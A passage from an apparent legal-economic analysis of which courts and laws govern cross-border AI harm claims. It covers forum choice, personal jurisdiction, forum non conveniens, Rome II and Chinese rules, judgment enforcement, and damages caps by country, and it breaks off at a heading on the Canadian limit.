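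Prices do even less to protect people who never chose the product. Klerman says his analysis applies mainly to injured consumers, and that the case against letting manufacturers choose the court is stronger when someone else is injured. Krauss (2002), in *Product Liability and Game Theory*, makes an exception for such victims. If a stone thrown by a neighbour's lawn mower hits a child in New Jersey, he would apply New Jersey law even if the neighbour bought the mower in Pennsylvania. He considers these cases too rare to affect prices much, but they could be common with AI. Suppose a criminal subscribes to a system in C and uses it to attack a hospital in B. Under a rule based on the place of purchase, the hospital would have to sue in C. Under Krauss's exception, the law of B would apply, and the developer could not have included the risk in its prices in B.

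### Relying on other countries' courts for safety

Klerman also considers products that have the same design everywhere. He thinks manufacturers would be unlikely to make less safe versions for California even if it abolished product liability. A state could therefore abolish liability and get lower prices, while liability in other states kept products as safe as before. Its residents would save more on prices than they lost in compensation, because prices also cover litigation costs. But every state would have the same incentive, and if they all abolished liability, products would become more dangerous.

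In the three-country example, suppose B has raised its share to 80% and the developer has bought the measure. People in B receive $8 million a year in compensation for the remaining harm. If the price of the service in B covers this compensation plus $2 million of legal costs, they pay $10 million to receive $8 million. Abolishing liability would leave them $2 million better off if nothing else changed. But the developer's saving from the measure would fall to $8.5 million, so the developer would stop paying for it, and people in B would suffer another $10 million of harm. B is too large a part of the market to rely on liability in other countries to keep the measure in place. If there were fifty countries like B, each could abolish liability without affecting the developer's decision, so each would be tempted to.

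Klerman adapted this argument from work on medical malpractice, including Arlen's *Contracting Over Liability* (2010). Arlen argues that liability leads doctors and hospitals to invest in safety that benefits all their patients, including future ones. A patient who gives up her right to sue in return for cheaper treatment hardly affects that investment, so informed patients may each give up a right that they would all be better off keeping. For this reason, Arlen calls both medical care and liability collective goods. She disagrees with scholars who would let patients make this trade on the theory that an informed patient would do so only if it made her better off.

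The same reasoning applies to AI users who accept terms that limit a developer's liability, and to small countries that pass such limits. A country has more reason to cut liability after a developer has trained and released a model, because the cut can no longer make the training less careful. It can only affect how the developer monitors that model and builds the next one.

Klerman thinks states are unlikely to abolish liability entirely. If manufacturers don't set a separate price for each state, residents would lose all their compensation and gain little from lower prices. Many people would also rather pay more and be compensated if they are injured, especially since private insurance does not cover pain and suffering. If states still proved too lenient, he suggests letting victims sue where they live, because he expects that rule to favour plaintiffs and so counter the leniency. He does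 not show that the two biases are similar in size. His point about prices is strongest for a free chatbot, because its users could not get a price cut.

### Generous awards at outsiders' expense

Where prices don't vary, a state can have the opposite temptation. In a 1988 essay, the law professor Michael McConnell argued that states gain by making product liability too generous, because local plaintiffs receive the money and people elsewhere pay most of it. Krauss develops this argument as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The first number in each pair is the benefit to state A and the second is the benefit to state B.

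| | B has a neutral rule | B favours its own plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| A has a neutral rule | 40, 40 | −10, 55 |
| A favours its own plaintiffs | 55, −10 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A gains 15 by favouring its own plaintiffs. The same is true of B, so each ends up with 5, when each would have had 40 if both had stayed neutral. Krauss says the figures are arbitrary and only their order matters. If manufacturers could charge each state for the cost of its own law, a state that favoured its plaintiffs would get 5 and a neutral one would get 40, whatever the other did.

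At least one judge openly reasoned this way. Richard Neely, of West Virginia's highest court, wrote in a 1988 book that he had felt motivated to adjust product liability rules when this would bring money into the state. In *Blankenship v. General Motors* (1991), his court had to decide who should prove how much a car's design had worsened a driver's injuries in a crash. According to Krauss, the court put the burden on the manufacturer even though it thought putting it on the driver was more sensible. West Virginians were already paying for other states' generous verdicts whenever they bought a car, and the court saw no reason to deny them the same benefit. It announced that it would follow the most generous rule in any similar case where states disagreed.

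The evidence that courts generally behave like this is mixed. Krauss cites a study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok that found elected state judges biased against companies from other states, but no such bias in federal courts hearing disputes between citizens of different states. Symeonides, in *Choice of Law for Products Liability*, reviewed American cases from 1989 to 2004. When the purchase, the victim's home and the injury were all in one state, courts applied that state's law 79% of the time, whichever side it favoured. This suggests that judges don't simply choose the law that pays local victims most. But it is weak evidence about whether courts make their own state's law more generous, as Neely's court did.

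The rules in Krauss's table are also already right at the start, so making them more generous does damage. In the three-country example, the developer starts by paying for only 38% of the harm, and B's more generous law makes people in all three countries safer. Even if B made the developer pay for 150% of the harm in B, the average across the three countries would be only 78%. Krauss notes that a manufacturer may respond to stricter liability in a populous state by changing its design nationwide. He treats this as an ordinary side effect of one state's law on another, but it can be a considerable benefit when developers don't pay for most of the harm.

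High damages in one country can still lead to wasteful spending or fail to improve safety. If B's courts awarded 150% of the harm, the developer would spend up to $15 million on a local filter that prevented only $10 million of harm there. And an award improves safety only if the developer could have avoided it by being more careful. If B's courts made the developer pay for illnesses that its chatbot had not caused, more care would not reduce those payments, so they would give the developer no reason to spend more on safety.

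### Competition between firms based in different countries

Letting everyone sue in A produced the largest saving in the three-country example, but it puts companies based in A at a disadvantage abroad. Sykes (2008), in *Transnational Forum Shopping as a Trade and Investment Issue*, compares the effect to a discriminatory tariff or tax. Foreign victims can use American courts against some companies and not others, so companies selling in the same market face different liability costs, and customers may buy from the less efficient producer. In the summary of an earlier version, reproduced in George (2007), *Transnational Tort Litigation as a Trade and Investment Issue*, Sykes adds that the problem arises even if the law where the harm happened is clearly worse than American law.

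Suppose a developer based in A competes for customers in C with a local rival that has spent less on safety. The figures are per customer per year.

| | Developer based in A | Rival based in C |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost, including safety | $20 | $21 |
| Harm caused | $4 | $10 |
| Total cost to society | $24 | $31 |
| Cost to the firm if victims can sue where it is based | $23.20 | $21.50 |
| Cost to the firm if all victims sue in C | $20.20 | $21.50 |

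If victims can sue each company where it is based, the rival can undercut the safer developer, and each customer who switches costs society another $7. If all victims have to sue in C, the safer developer is cheaper. But it would then pay for only 5% of the harm to its customers in C, so its safety spending might exceed what it saves in damages. Suppose $3 of its running cost goes to safety, and it would cause $10 of harm without that spending. If it considered only its customers in C, it would stop spending on safety, because that would reduce its cost, including damages, from $20.20 to $17.50.

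If claims by A's residents in A's courts are enough to make a company-wide safety measure worthwhile for the developer, C's victims can sue at home without losing any protection, and the tariff disappears. But if the measure is worthwhile only when the developer also faces claims from C's victims in A's courts, requiring those victims to sue at home makes everyone less safe. Sykes accepts that limiting victims to the law and courts of the place where they were harmed is not always efficient.

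Klerman applies a similar argument about competition to foreign manufacturers selling in the United States. If their American victims had to sue abroad, companies from countries with weak product liability law would have an advantage, and American companies might be tempted to relocate. Sykes and Klerman would both treat competitors equally by making companies that sell in the same market answer to the same courts. This favours courts in the place of harm or purchase over those where the firm is based, but it does not raise C's 5%.

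Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, argues that a choice of courts gives access to justice to victims who might otherwise have nowhere to go, helps private lawsuits enforce regulations, and encourages courts to develop the law. Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests affected 11 million cars, and owners, dealers and shareholders sued in many countries. Bookman accepts that one might see their lawyers as opportunists looking for the largest possible payment, but she finds it natural that people harmed all over the world would try to hold the company accountable wherever they could. She also describes an Austrian student who grew tired of waiting for the Irish privacy regulator to act against Facebook, took his complaint to Austria, and invited users from around the world to assign him their claims.

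The three-country example supports Bookman on access to justice, since C's victims recover 80% of their losses when they can sue in A, up from 5%. A choice of courts can also keep a change in one country's law from reducing safety. If all victims could sue in either A or B, and the developer paid 80% of the harm in both, victims would respond to a cap in A by suing in B, and the developer would still save $24 million by buying the measure. This result assumes that B's courts would accept claims from people injured elsewhere. The choice of courts would not address Sykes's concern, because the rival in C would still pay only 5% of the harm.

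Letting plaintiffs choose the court has another drawback if courts compete for cases. In a review for Jotwell, Hylton describes Klerman and Greg Reilly's theory of "forum selling", in which plaintiffs choose the court that offers them the most, so some judges adopt procedures that attract plaintiffs in order to bring prestige and business to the area. The Eastern District of Texas received almost a quarter of American patent infringement cases in 2012 and 2013. Companies may then behave as if the harshest court's rules applied everywhere. This could make AI developers too cautious, or it could improve safety where they currently pay for little of the harm. Whytock (2022), in *Transnational Litigation in U.S. Courts*, tests the common belief that forum shopping by foreign plaintiffs has brought many transnational cases to the United States.

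### Moving the company or leaving the market

If liability depends on where a firm is based, the firm can reduce it by moving. In the three-country example, a developer sued only in A would buy the measure for $16 million and pay 80% of the remaining $30 million of harm, for a total of $40 million a year. Suppose it moves to C, and A's courts then hear claims only from people injured in A. Victims in each country sue at home, so the developer drops the measure and pays damages of $16 million in A, $6 million in B and $1 million in C. Moving saves it $17 million a year, less any cost of losing staff, investors and customers.

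A could try to keep the developer by capping damages. With A's share at 50%, staying would cost the developer $30 million a year and moving would reduce that to $17 million. The cap would therefore cause all three countries to lose the safety measure, and the developer would still save $13 million a year by moving. If all victims sue where they are injured, moving changes nothing, as Krauss points out.

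Bruce Hay, another law professor, thought that states with laws generous to victims might be restrained by the threat that manufacturers would leave. Many American courts apply the law of the state with the greatest interest in the case, which sometimes lets a victim use the law of the manufacturer's state when it is more generous than her own. Manufacturers would then have a reason to locate in lenient states. Hay predicted that lenient states would adopt this approach to attract them, but reported that generous states had been more likely to adopt it. Krauss concludes that the approach mostly helps local plaintiffs. In one of his examples, a New Jersey court let the family of a woman killed in Georgia sue a New Jersey manufacturer after Georgia's time limit had passed, saying that its concern for victims outweighed any fear of discouraging manufacturing. These cases concern factories, and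 a software company might find it easier to move its headquarters.

A developer can also reduce its exposure to liability without moving, by supplying its model to a local company that deals with the public. Klerman sees a case for protecting makers of cheap components from being sued in the place where the finished product was sold, because the victim can recover full damages from the final manufacturer. He makes an exception when the final manufacturer cannot pay, which might well be true of a small company selling a medical chatbot.

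Arlen and MacLeod (2003) found a similar problem in American health care, where managed care organisations both insure patients and influence their treatment. Many doctors could not pay awards large enough to make up for all the negligent injuries that never lead to liability. If only doctors are liable for their mistakes, the organisation may prefer to leave decisions to doctors with few assets, because it would be fully liable for decisions it made itself. Arlen and MacLeod would make the organisation liable for its doctors' negligence whether or not it controlled them directly. By the same reasoning, if victims in B can sue only the local chatbot company, B's courts could award full damages and still leave the developer with little reason to make its model safer.

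Finally, a developer can withdraw from a country whose courts cost it too much. Klerman thinks a manufacturer is unlikely to give up a whole American state for this reason, but a small country may bring in much less revenue. Suppose again that victims sue at home and B has raised its share to 80%. The developer spends $16 million on the measure and expects to pay $16.5 million for the remaining harm, or $32.5 million in all. If it leaves B, the measure is no longer worth buying, and the developer expects to pay $17 million for the harm in A and C. It will therefore leave if its business in B earns less than the difference, $15.5 million a year, before these costs. People in B would then lose the service, and people in A and C would lose the protection of the measure.

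## Which courts can hear an AI case and whose law they apply

A court that hears a case may apply another country's law. For example, a Kenyan injured by an English company's product can usually sue in England, but the English court will normally apply Kenyan law, including Kenyan rules on damages. The three-country example was simpler because victims who could sue in country A also got the benefit of A's law.

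### Where American courts have power over a developer

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) describes two kinds of personal jurisdiction. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against a company, even one about events on another continent. Normally only courts in the state where the company is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business have general jurisdiction. Courts elsewhere have only specific jurisdiction, which covers claims that arise out of or relate to what the company has chosen to do in the court's state. Anyone in the world can therefore sue a San Francisco-based Delaware corporation in California or Delaware, while a Texas court can generally hear only claims connected with the company's business in Texas.

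The connection does not have to be very close. In one of the two cases the U.S. Supreme Court decided together, Markkaya Gullett died in Montana when the tread came off a tyre on her Ford Explorer. Ford argued that Montana's courts had no power over it because it had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington state. The Court disagreed, because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana. By the same reasoning, a developer that markets a chatbot in Montana could not avoid Montana's courts just because it had trained the model in California.

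In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), people from other states wanted to join Californians in suing a drug company in California, which was not the company's home state. The U.S. Supreme Court did not allow it because their injuries had no connection to California. A firm therefore tends to face suits either where the harm occurred, under specific jurisdiction, or where it is based, under general jurisdiction. Claimants normally cannot sue together in a third state to get more generous juries.

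A company that sells through an intermediary may be harder to sue. According to *The New Privity in Personal Jurisdiction* (Lahav, 2022), for more than a century people could sue a manufacturer in the state where its product injured them. That changed in 2011, when the Supreme Court stopped a New Jersey worker from suing in that state's courts over a metal-cutting machine whose British maker sold through an Ohio dealer. Lahav thinks the Ford decision corrected the trend, but the Court did not overrule the 2011 case. A foreign developer whose model reaches Americans only through another company's product could still rely on that case.

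Federal appeals courts disagree about when an online company can be sued in a state where people use its website. Freshfields' *If You’re Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026) compares two rulings. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian accused the Canadian company Shopify of putting tracking software on his device without his consent. Shopify argued that it served the whole country and had not singled out California. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected this argument because it would let a company direct its business at all fifty states and escape specific jurisdiction in every one. In *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, would not let a customer sue the pizza chain Papa Johns there over code that recorded visits to its website. The customer needed at least to allege that the company knew a visitor was in Pennsylvania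 before it sent the code.

A developer that bills its users usually knows where they live, so even the Third Circuit might let those users sue in their home states. Someone who used a free chatbot without an account would have a weaker argument for jurisdiction there.

The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, welcomes the Ninth Circuit's view in *Briskin* that the internet needs no special rules but deplores the result. The court has since applied *Briskin* to a foreign subscription business in *John Doe 1; John Doe 2 v. Fenix International Limited* (2026), where customers accused the British company behind OnlyFans of breaking California's law on automatic renewals. The company had more than 10,000 Californian subscriptions and earned $400 million a year from consumers in the state, which the judges considered enough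 to show that it had aimed its business at California. The decision is not binding precedent, and it left the trial judge to consider whether jurisdiction would be reasonable and whether a court elsewhere would be more suitable.

States can widen their courts' reach by treating a company's registration to do business as consent to be sued there. Eckert Seamans' *U.S. Supreme Court Finds Consent through Registration Sufficient for Personal Jurisdiction* (2023) describes the case of Robert Mallory, who worked for the railway company Norfolk Southern in Ohio and Virginia, developed cancer and sued the company in Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court upheld the Pennsylvania law that allowed him to sue there. The law firm Davis+Gilbert thinks other states may copy the law, but adds that Justice Alito suggested it might violate the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce.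 If large states adopted such laws, an AI developer registered there could face claims in those states even if it was based elsewhere and the harm happened elsewhere.

States can also narrow their courts' jurisdiction. *Personal Jurisdiction and Federalism* gives the example of Delaware, which could make it harder to sue Delaware companies in its courts, perhaps to attract business. Whether foreign victims can sue a developer in its home court therefore depends partly on whether that state allows it.

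### When a home court declines the case

A home court that has jurisdiction may still turn away a foreign victim under forum non conveniens. The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), arose from the crash of a small plane in the Scottish Highlands that killed the pilot and all five passengers, all of them Scottish. One American firm had made the plane in Pennsylvania, and another had made its propellers in Ohio. The passengers' representative, who was their lawyer's secretary, admitted that she had sued in the United States because its law was more favourable. Scotland had no strict liability in tort, and relatives there could recover only for the loss of support and society.

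The U.S. Supreme Court approved the dismissal of the case. Under its test, a judge first checks that another court can hear the dispute. In this case, both manufacturers had agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the Scottish courts and not to argue that the claims were filed too late. The judge then decides how much weight to give the claimant's choice of court. The judge gives it considerable weight if she is suing in her own country, because she has probably chosen a convenient court, but less if she is a foreigner.

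Next, the judge weighs private and public interests. The private ones include access to evidence, the ability to compel witnesses to attend, and the cost of the trial. In *Piper*, the design records were in the United States, but the wreckage and many important witnesses were in Britain. The manufacturers also wanted to blame the pilot, the plane's owner and the charter company, but could not bring them into an American trial. The public ones include crowded courts, the burden on jurors, the difficulty of applying foreign law, and the local interest in the dispute. Appeals courts overturn the decision only if the judge clearly abused his or her discretion.

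The passengers' representative argued that a court should not send claimants to a country with less generous law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because claimants usually choose the court whose rules favour them most. Almost any dismissal would leave them worse off, so the proposed rule would make the doctrine that allows these dismissals virtually useless. It would also require judges to compare two countries' laws in detail before each decision, and it would draw more foreign claimants to America's crowded courts. Less favourable law can therefore carry substantial weight only when the foreign remedy is so inadequate that it is "no remedy at all", and a smaller award does not meet that standard.

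The Court also rejected the argument that an American trial would encourage manufacturers to make safer products, saying that any additional deterrence was likely to be insignificant. That may be true of one plane crash, but the doctrine applies to every foreign claim, and in the three-country example the foreign victims' claims together made the safety measure worth buying.

State courts have their own versions of the doctrine. In *Stangvik v. Shiley Inc* (1991), the families of two men from Norway and Sweden sued a Californian company over heart valve implants. The California Supreme Court presumed that a company's home state is a convenient place to sue it, but still upheld an order suspending the cases so that the families could sue in Scandinavia.

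Forum non conveniens therefore shifts a developer's liability exposure towards the place of harm, though perhaps less strongly in some AI cases than in plane crashes. If a person injures herself after following a chatbot's advice, there may be no foreign party to blame, such as a pilot or charter company, and the developer's servers may hold the whole conversation. The patient harmed by the drug-dosing system in the first section would find it harder to keep her case in California, because the developer would want to blame the clinic and doctors in her own country.

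### Different laws for liability and damages

An American judge who keeps a foreign claim still has to decide which law governs it. In *Piper*, the trial judge thought Pennsylvania law would govern the claim against the plane maker and Scottish law the claim against the propeller maker, while the appeals court thought American law would govern both. Many US courts choose the law separately for each issue, a practice lawyers call dépeçage. A judge might use French law to decide whether a developer was careless and California law to decide how much it owes.

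California's courts look at which place has an interest in applying its own rule. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Mexican resident died in a California car accident, and his family sued Californian drivers. Mexican law would have limited the damages to about $2,000. The California Supreme Court reasoned that such a limit was meant to protect Mexican defendants, and since there were none, it applied California law. On this reasoning, a Californian AI developer could not benefit from a damages cap in the victim's country.

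However, the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a man breathed in asbestos in Oklahoma, moved to California and fell ill decades later. The same court applied an Oklahoma time limit that ended his claim, because a state normally has the strongest interest in what happens inside its borders. A developer would cite this case to argue that the relevant events took place where the victim used the chatbot. The victim could reply that the careless design and testing took place in California. Depending on which argument wins, a Californian court could decide the developer's liability under the law of the place of harm or the law of the firm's home state.

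### European rules

In the European Union, the Brussels I Regulation determines where a claimant can sue a defendant based in a member state. Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* explains how it would apply to AI. Article 4 lets the claimant sue in the defendant's home country, and Article 7(2) also lets a tort claimant sue where the harmful event occurred. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to cover both the place where the damage occurred and the place of the event that caused it, which for a defective product is the place of manufacture. Someone injured in France by a German developer's chatbot could therefore sue in France or Germany.

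These places can be hard to identify for software. One company might develop an algorithm in Spain, and another might build it into an application in Poland. In a case about Volkswagen's rigged emissions software, the Court of Justice located the damage where the customer bought the car, but a free chatbot has no place of purchase. The problem is probably worse for financial losses than for bodily injuries, since an injured person is in one place when the injury happens.

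The Brussels I regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction over firms from outside the EU to each member state's own law. Under Article 14 of the French Civil Code, French citizens can sue a foreign defendant in France even if the dispute has no other link with the country, and Brussels I extends this right to anyone domiciled in France. The regulation also lets consumers bring contract claims at home against a foreign company that directs its business to their country.

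Another regulation, Rome II, determines which law governs most tort claims. It applies wherever the defendant is based and can require a European court to apply the law of a country outside the EU. Article 4 selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead, and a court can depart from either rule when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. *Forward to the Past* (von Hein, 2022) gives an economic reason for starting with the place of injury, which is that a business has to bear the cost of the harm it causes abroad and potential victims can buy insurance that suits the law they know.

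Article 5 sets the order in which laws are considered in product cases. The law of the country where the victim habitually resides comes first, then the law of the country where she acquired the product, then the law of the country where the injury occurred. Each applies only if the product was on the market in that country. If the producer could not reasonably have foreseen that the product would be marketed there, the law of the producer's own country applies. Fossati expects the victim's residence to determine which law applies in most cases about online AI, because a developer that offers a service worldwide will struggle to prove that it did not foresee users in a particular country.

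Under Article 15, the same law also governs the extent of liability and the assessment of damages. If a Kenyan sues a French developer in Paris, the French judge will normally apply Kenyan law to the size of the award as well as to liability, so she will not normally receive French levels of compensation. Suing in France could still raise the share of harm that the developer pays for if the main obstacles in Kenya were slow courts or uncollectable judgments. In the three-country example, suing abroad would raise C's 5% share if it is low because few victims there can find a lawyer, but not if it is low because C's law awards very little.

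As an exception for environmental damage, Article 7 of Rome II lets the victim choose the law of the country where the polluter acted, so a factory cannot benefit from weak liability rules in a neighboring country it pollutes. People harmed by AI have no similar choice. Rome II also excludes defamation and violations of privacy, which each country handles under its own rules.

### England, Canada and China

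England left the Brussels I system after Brexit but kept Rome II. A claimant can sue an English company in England as of right, but usually needs the court's permission to sue a foreign one, which she can seek if she suffered damage in England. English judges also use forum non conveniens, but are more willing than American judges to consider whether the claimant could get justice elsewhere. In *Lubbe v Cape* (2000), the House of Lords allowed thousands of South Africans with asbestos-related claims to sue an English company in England because they could not have paid for lawyers in South Africa.

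English courts used to apply their own rules when calculating damages for foreign accidents. In *Harding v Wealands* (2006), an Englishman injured in the Australian state of New South Wales recovered damages in England without the state's limits on compensation, because the House of Lords classified those limits as procedure and courts follow their own procedural rules. Article 15 of Rome II ended this practice for later accidents. A claimant in the same position would now recover only what the law of New South Wales allows.

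Under *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), a Canadian provincial court can hear a tort case if, for example, the defendant is based or does business in the province or committed the tort there. The defendant can try to show that the connection is too weak or that another court is clearly more appropriate. Since *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), Canadian courts have generally applied the law of the place where the tort occurred, so cases tend to be heard where the harm happened and under that place's law. But Canadian courts still treat the calculation of damages partly as procedure, so they can apply some of their own limits on damages to a foreign injury.

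China's courts can hear a tort claim where the defendant is based or where the tort occurred. For online torts, the Supreme People's Court counts the victim's home as a place where the tort occurred, so a Chinese user can sue a foreign developer where the user lives. A 2023 amendment to the Civil Procedure Law allowed cases against foreign defendants when there is any other "appropriate connection" to China, and added a version of forum non conveniens.

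Article 45 of China's 2010 choice-of-law statute applies the law of the victim's habitual residence to product liability claims by default, but lets the victim choose the law of the defendant's principal place of business or of the place of injury instead. A Brazilian injured by a Chinese developer's product could therefore ask a Chinese court to apply Chinese law if it was more generous than Brazil's. This ties a developer's liability more closely to the law of its home country than Rome II does, though it is uncertain whether a Chinese court would treat a chatbot as a product.

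### Collecting on a foreign judgment

A California statute contains the usual American presumption in favour of recognising foreign money judgments, with an exception for countries without impartial courts. Californian judges accept that the foreign court had jurisdiction if, for example, the company took part in the case voluntarily, agreed in advance to that court's jurisdiction, or had an office in the country and the claim arose from business done there. The statute does not cover fines and penalties.

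A developer that gets a case moved out of an American court may make a later foreign judgment easier to enforce. In 1995, after a helicopter crash in the Yangtze River, two Chinese companies sued the manufacturer, Robinson Helicopter, in Los Angeles. Robinson persuaded the judge that China was the better place for the case and agreed to accept jurisdiction there. A court in Hubei province later awarded the companies about $6.5 million. Robinson fought enforcement in California and lost, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2011. A defendant that obtains a dismissal for forum non conveniens usually has to make a similar promise, as the manufacturers did in *Piper*, so it cannot later object that the foreign court had no power over it.

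Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. China has no such treaty with the United States, but in 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment because American courts had enforced a judgment from Hubei. Guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued at the end of 2021 broadened reciprocity to include countries that have never enforced a Chinese judgment but whose law would allow it. The guidance also lets judges refuse to enforce punitive damages that exceed the actual loss.

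Many other countries are reluctant to enforce punitive damages. In 1992, Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment but not its $400,000 in punitive damages. The French Cour de cassation decided in 2010 that punitive damages are acceptable in principle, but not when they are out of proportion to the harm. It refused to enforce a Californian judgment whose punitive part slightly exceeded the cost of repairing a defective boat. English legislation forbids courts to enforce awards that multiply the compensation. In 2003, however, Canada's Supreme Court enforced a Florida judgment that included punitive damages. Punitive damages in an American court are therefore a smaller threat to a French or Chinese developer with few assets in the United States than to a Californian one, even when both cause the same harm.

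Under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, countries enforce one another's civil judgments. It has applied in most of the EU since 2023 and in the United Kingdom since 2025. The United States has signed it but is not bound by it. For bodily injury, one of the convention's main tests is whether the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment, wherever the harm occurred. A judgment from the developer's home country could easily meet this test, but one from the user's country might not if the relevant act was training or releasing the model elsewhere. The convention also excludes defamation and privacy, and lets courts refuse to enforce damages beyond the actual loss.

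### A French user and a Californian chatbot

Suppose a woman living in Lyon asks a chatbot about her medicines. It gives her dangerous advice, and she suffers permanent kidney damage. The developer has its headquarters and most of its assets in San Francisco.

If she sues in France, the court can hear the case under Article 14 of the Civil Code or because the injury happened there. France is one of seven EU countries bound by a 1973 Hague convention on product liability, which takes priority over Rome II. Fossati considers it uncertain whether the convention covers software, since its definition of a product does not mention intangible goods, but he cites the legal scholar Kirsten Henckel, who argues that it was meant to include everything made by people. The answer hardly matters in this case, because the user lives in France, obtained the service there and was injured there, so the convention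 and Rome II both lead to French law. French law would decide whether the developer was liable and how much it owed.

If the developer did not pay, she would have to enforce the judgment in California. Living in France would not be enough to convince a Californian judge that the French court had jurisdiction. She would have a stronger case if she showed that the company sold subscriptions in France, advertised in French or had a Paris office responsible for the service. Courts in California can enforce French judgments. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit allowed enforcement of a €2 million French award over the unauthorised copying of photographs of Picasso's work.

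If she sues in California instead, the developer cannot dispute jurisdiction but can ask the judge to leave the case to the French courts. She could point out that the people who designed and tested the chatbot work in San Francisco. The company could reply that her doctors and medical records are in Lyon and that French courts offer a real remedy, even if the award would be smaller. If the judge agreed with the company, she could sue again in France, and the company's promise to accept jurisdiction there would help her collect any award.

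If the judge kept the case, the two sides would argue about which law applies. Under the reasoning in *Hurtado*, France has little interest in protecting a Californian company from a large award, so Californian damages might apply. Under *McCann*, France's interest in events on its own territory might prevail. If French law applied, the French user would still gain American procedure, such as broad access to the company's internal documents, but not necessarily a larger award. Suing in France ties the developer's exposure to the place of harm, while suing in California could tie it to the company's base, but only if the user persuaded the judge both to keep the case and to apply Californian damages law.

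### Proposals for AI-specific rules

The European Parliament proposed special choice-of-law rules for AI in 2020. Its draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for harm on EU territory. For other systems, it would have created a common EU rule of fault-based liability but left compensation amounts and time limits for claims to the member state where the harm occurred. The proposal did not become law.

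von Hein called it a step backwards and compared it to American rules of the 1930s. If a high-risk system operated in Freiburg, Germany, injured someone in nearby Basel, Switzerland, the new strict liability would not apply. A consumer injured while travelling in the EU would lose the protection of her home country's law, which Rome II usually gives her against producers. The draft also had no exception for people who live in the same country and no flexibility for unusual cases.

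He also objected to separating liability from damages. Some countries have several kinds of fault-based liability, and a judge would have had to decide which one most resembled the new EU rule before finding the right compensation or time limit. Under the split, a developer would have faced the same standard of care throughout the EU but could have paid very different sums for the same injury, so its incentive to take precautions would still have varied with the place of harm.

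EU lawmakers have since passed other AI legislation without addressing the issue. Henckel (2023) pointed out in *Issues of conflicting laws* that the Commission's draft of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, contained no rules on liability or choice of law. According to Fossati, this leaves the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive with different geographical reach. The Act applies directly to a foreign company that puts an AI system on the EU market, while an injured person can use the directive only if choice-of-law rules make a member state's law apply.

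He considers basing both jurisdiction and the applicable law on the place where the damage had its greatest impact. This would give one court and one law, but he admits that judges would have so much discretion that neither side could predict the result. Using the developer's place of establishment would favour companies and the free movement of AI systems. It could also point to several countries, because many firms may help to make and sell one system. He prefers the victim's habitual residence, which points to one country and fits the protective purpose of EU product liability law.

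To balance this, Fossati would let a developer use the law of its own country if it proved that it had not intended to market the system where the victim lived. Courts would look at the language, currency, telephone number and web address the developer used. The exception would mostly reduce developers' exposure to liability, since a developer would invoke it only when its own country's law was more lenient. It might also encourage companies to withhold official support from small countries while people there continued to use their systems.

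His other proposal would extend some EU protections to people elsewhere. If a victim lives outside the EU, Rome II can lead a European court to apply a foreign law that lacks the protections of the Product Liability Directive. Fossati would have courts treat the rules of the directive and the AI Act as mandatory whenever they protect health, safety or fundamental rights. A Kenyan suing a French developer in France could then rely on European product liability rules, which would bring the developer's liability closer to what it faces at home. The proposal would not help a Kenyan suing a Californian developer in Kenya.

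The European Commission decided in January 2025 that it was too early to amend Rome II for AI, because approaches to the legal problems it raises were still emerging. Fossati finds this unsatisfactory, since the EU has already adopted detailed rules on how companies must build and sell AI systems. The case for waiting is stronger for bodily injuries, where the existing rules usually apply the law of the victim's home country anyway, than for financial losses that are hard to locate in any country.

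## How much courts may award, and proposals to change it for AI

Courts in rich countries generally try to compensate injured people in full for financial losses, including lost earnings and the cost of future care. They differ much more in what they award for pain and grief or as punishment, so what a developer owes for an accident depends on the kind of injury as well as on whose law applies. The table lists the main limits and guideline figures. It excludes medical malpractice, for which many US states have special caps.

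| Place | Pain and suffering after a severe injury | Family's non-financial loss after a death | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No cap | No cap | No fixed cap |
| Colorado | $1.5m | $2.125m | Usually no more than the compensation |
| Texas | No cap | No cap | $200,000, or twice the financial losses plus up to $750,000, whichever is greater |
| British Columbia | About C$475,000 | Nothing | Rare and small |
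| Alberta | About C$475,000 | C$82,000 for a partner or for both parents together, C$49,000 for each child | Rare and small |
| Ontario | About C$475,000 | No fixed cap | Rare and small |
| Germany | No cap; highest awards around €1m | About €10,000 per close relative | None |
| England | Guideline maximum of £493,000 | £15,120 in total | Very rare |
| Japan | Guideline of ¥28m | Guideline of ¥20m to ¥28m | None |

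California's malpractice cap protects healthcare providers, so a hospital that relied on a faulty AI system could owe much less than the system's developer. In 2026 the cap is $470,000 for injuries and $650,000 for deaths. California juries can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The state sets no fixed limit on punitive damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

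Colorado raised its caps to their current levels for lawsuits filed from 2025 onwards. The caps don't limit compensation for physical impairment or disfigurement, so someone with permanent brain damage could recover more than $1.5 million in non-financial damages. The Texas formula ties the limit on punitive damages to the victim's financial losses. A patient with $4 million in financial losses and $6 million in pain and suffering could receive up to $8.75 million in punitive damages. If a child's death caused only $20,000 in financial losses, the limit would be $790,000, however badly the developer had behaved.

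### The Canadian limit

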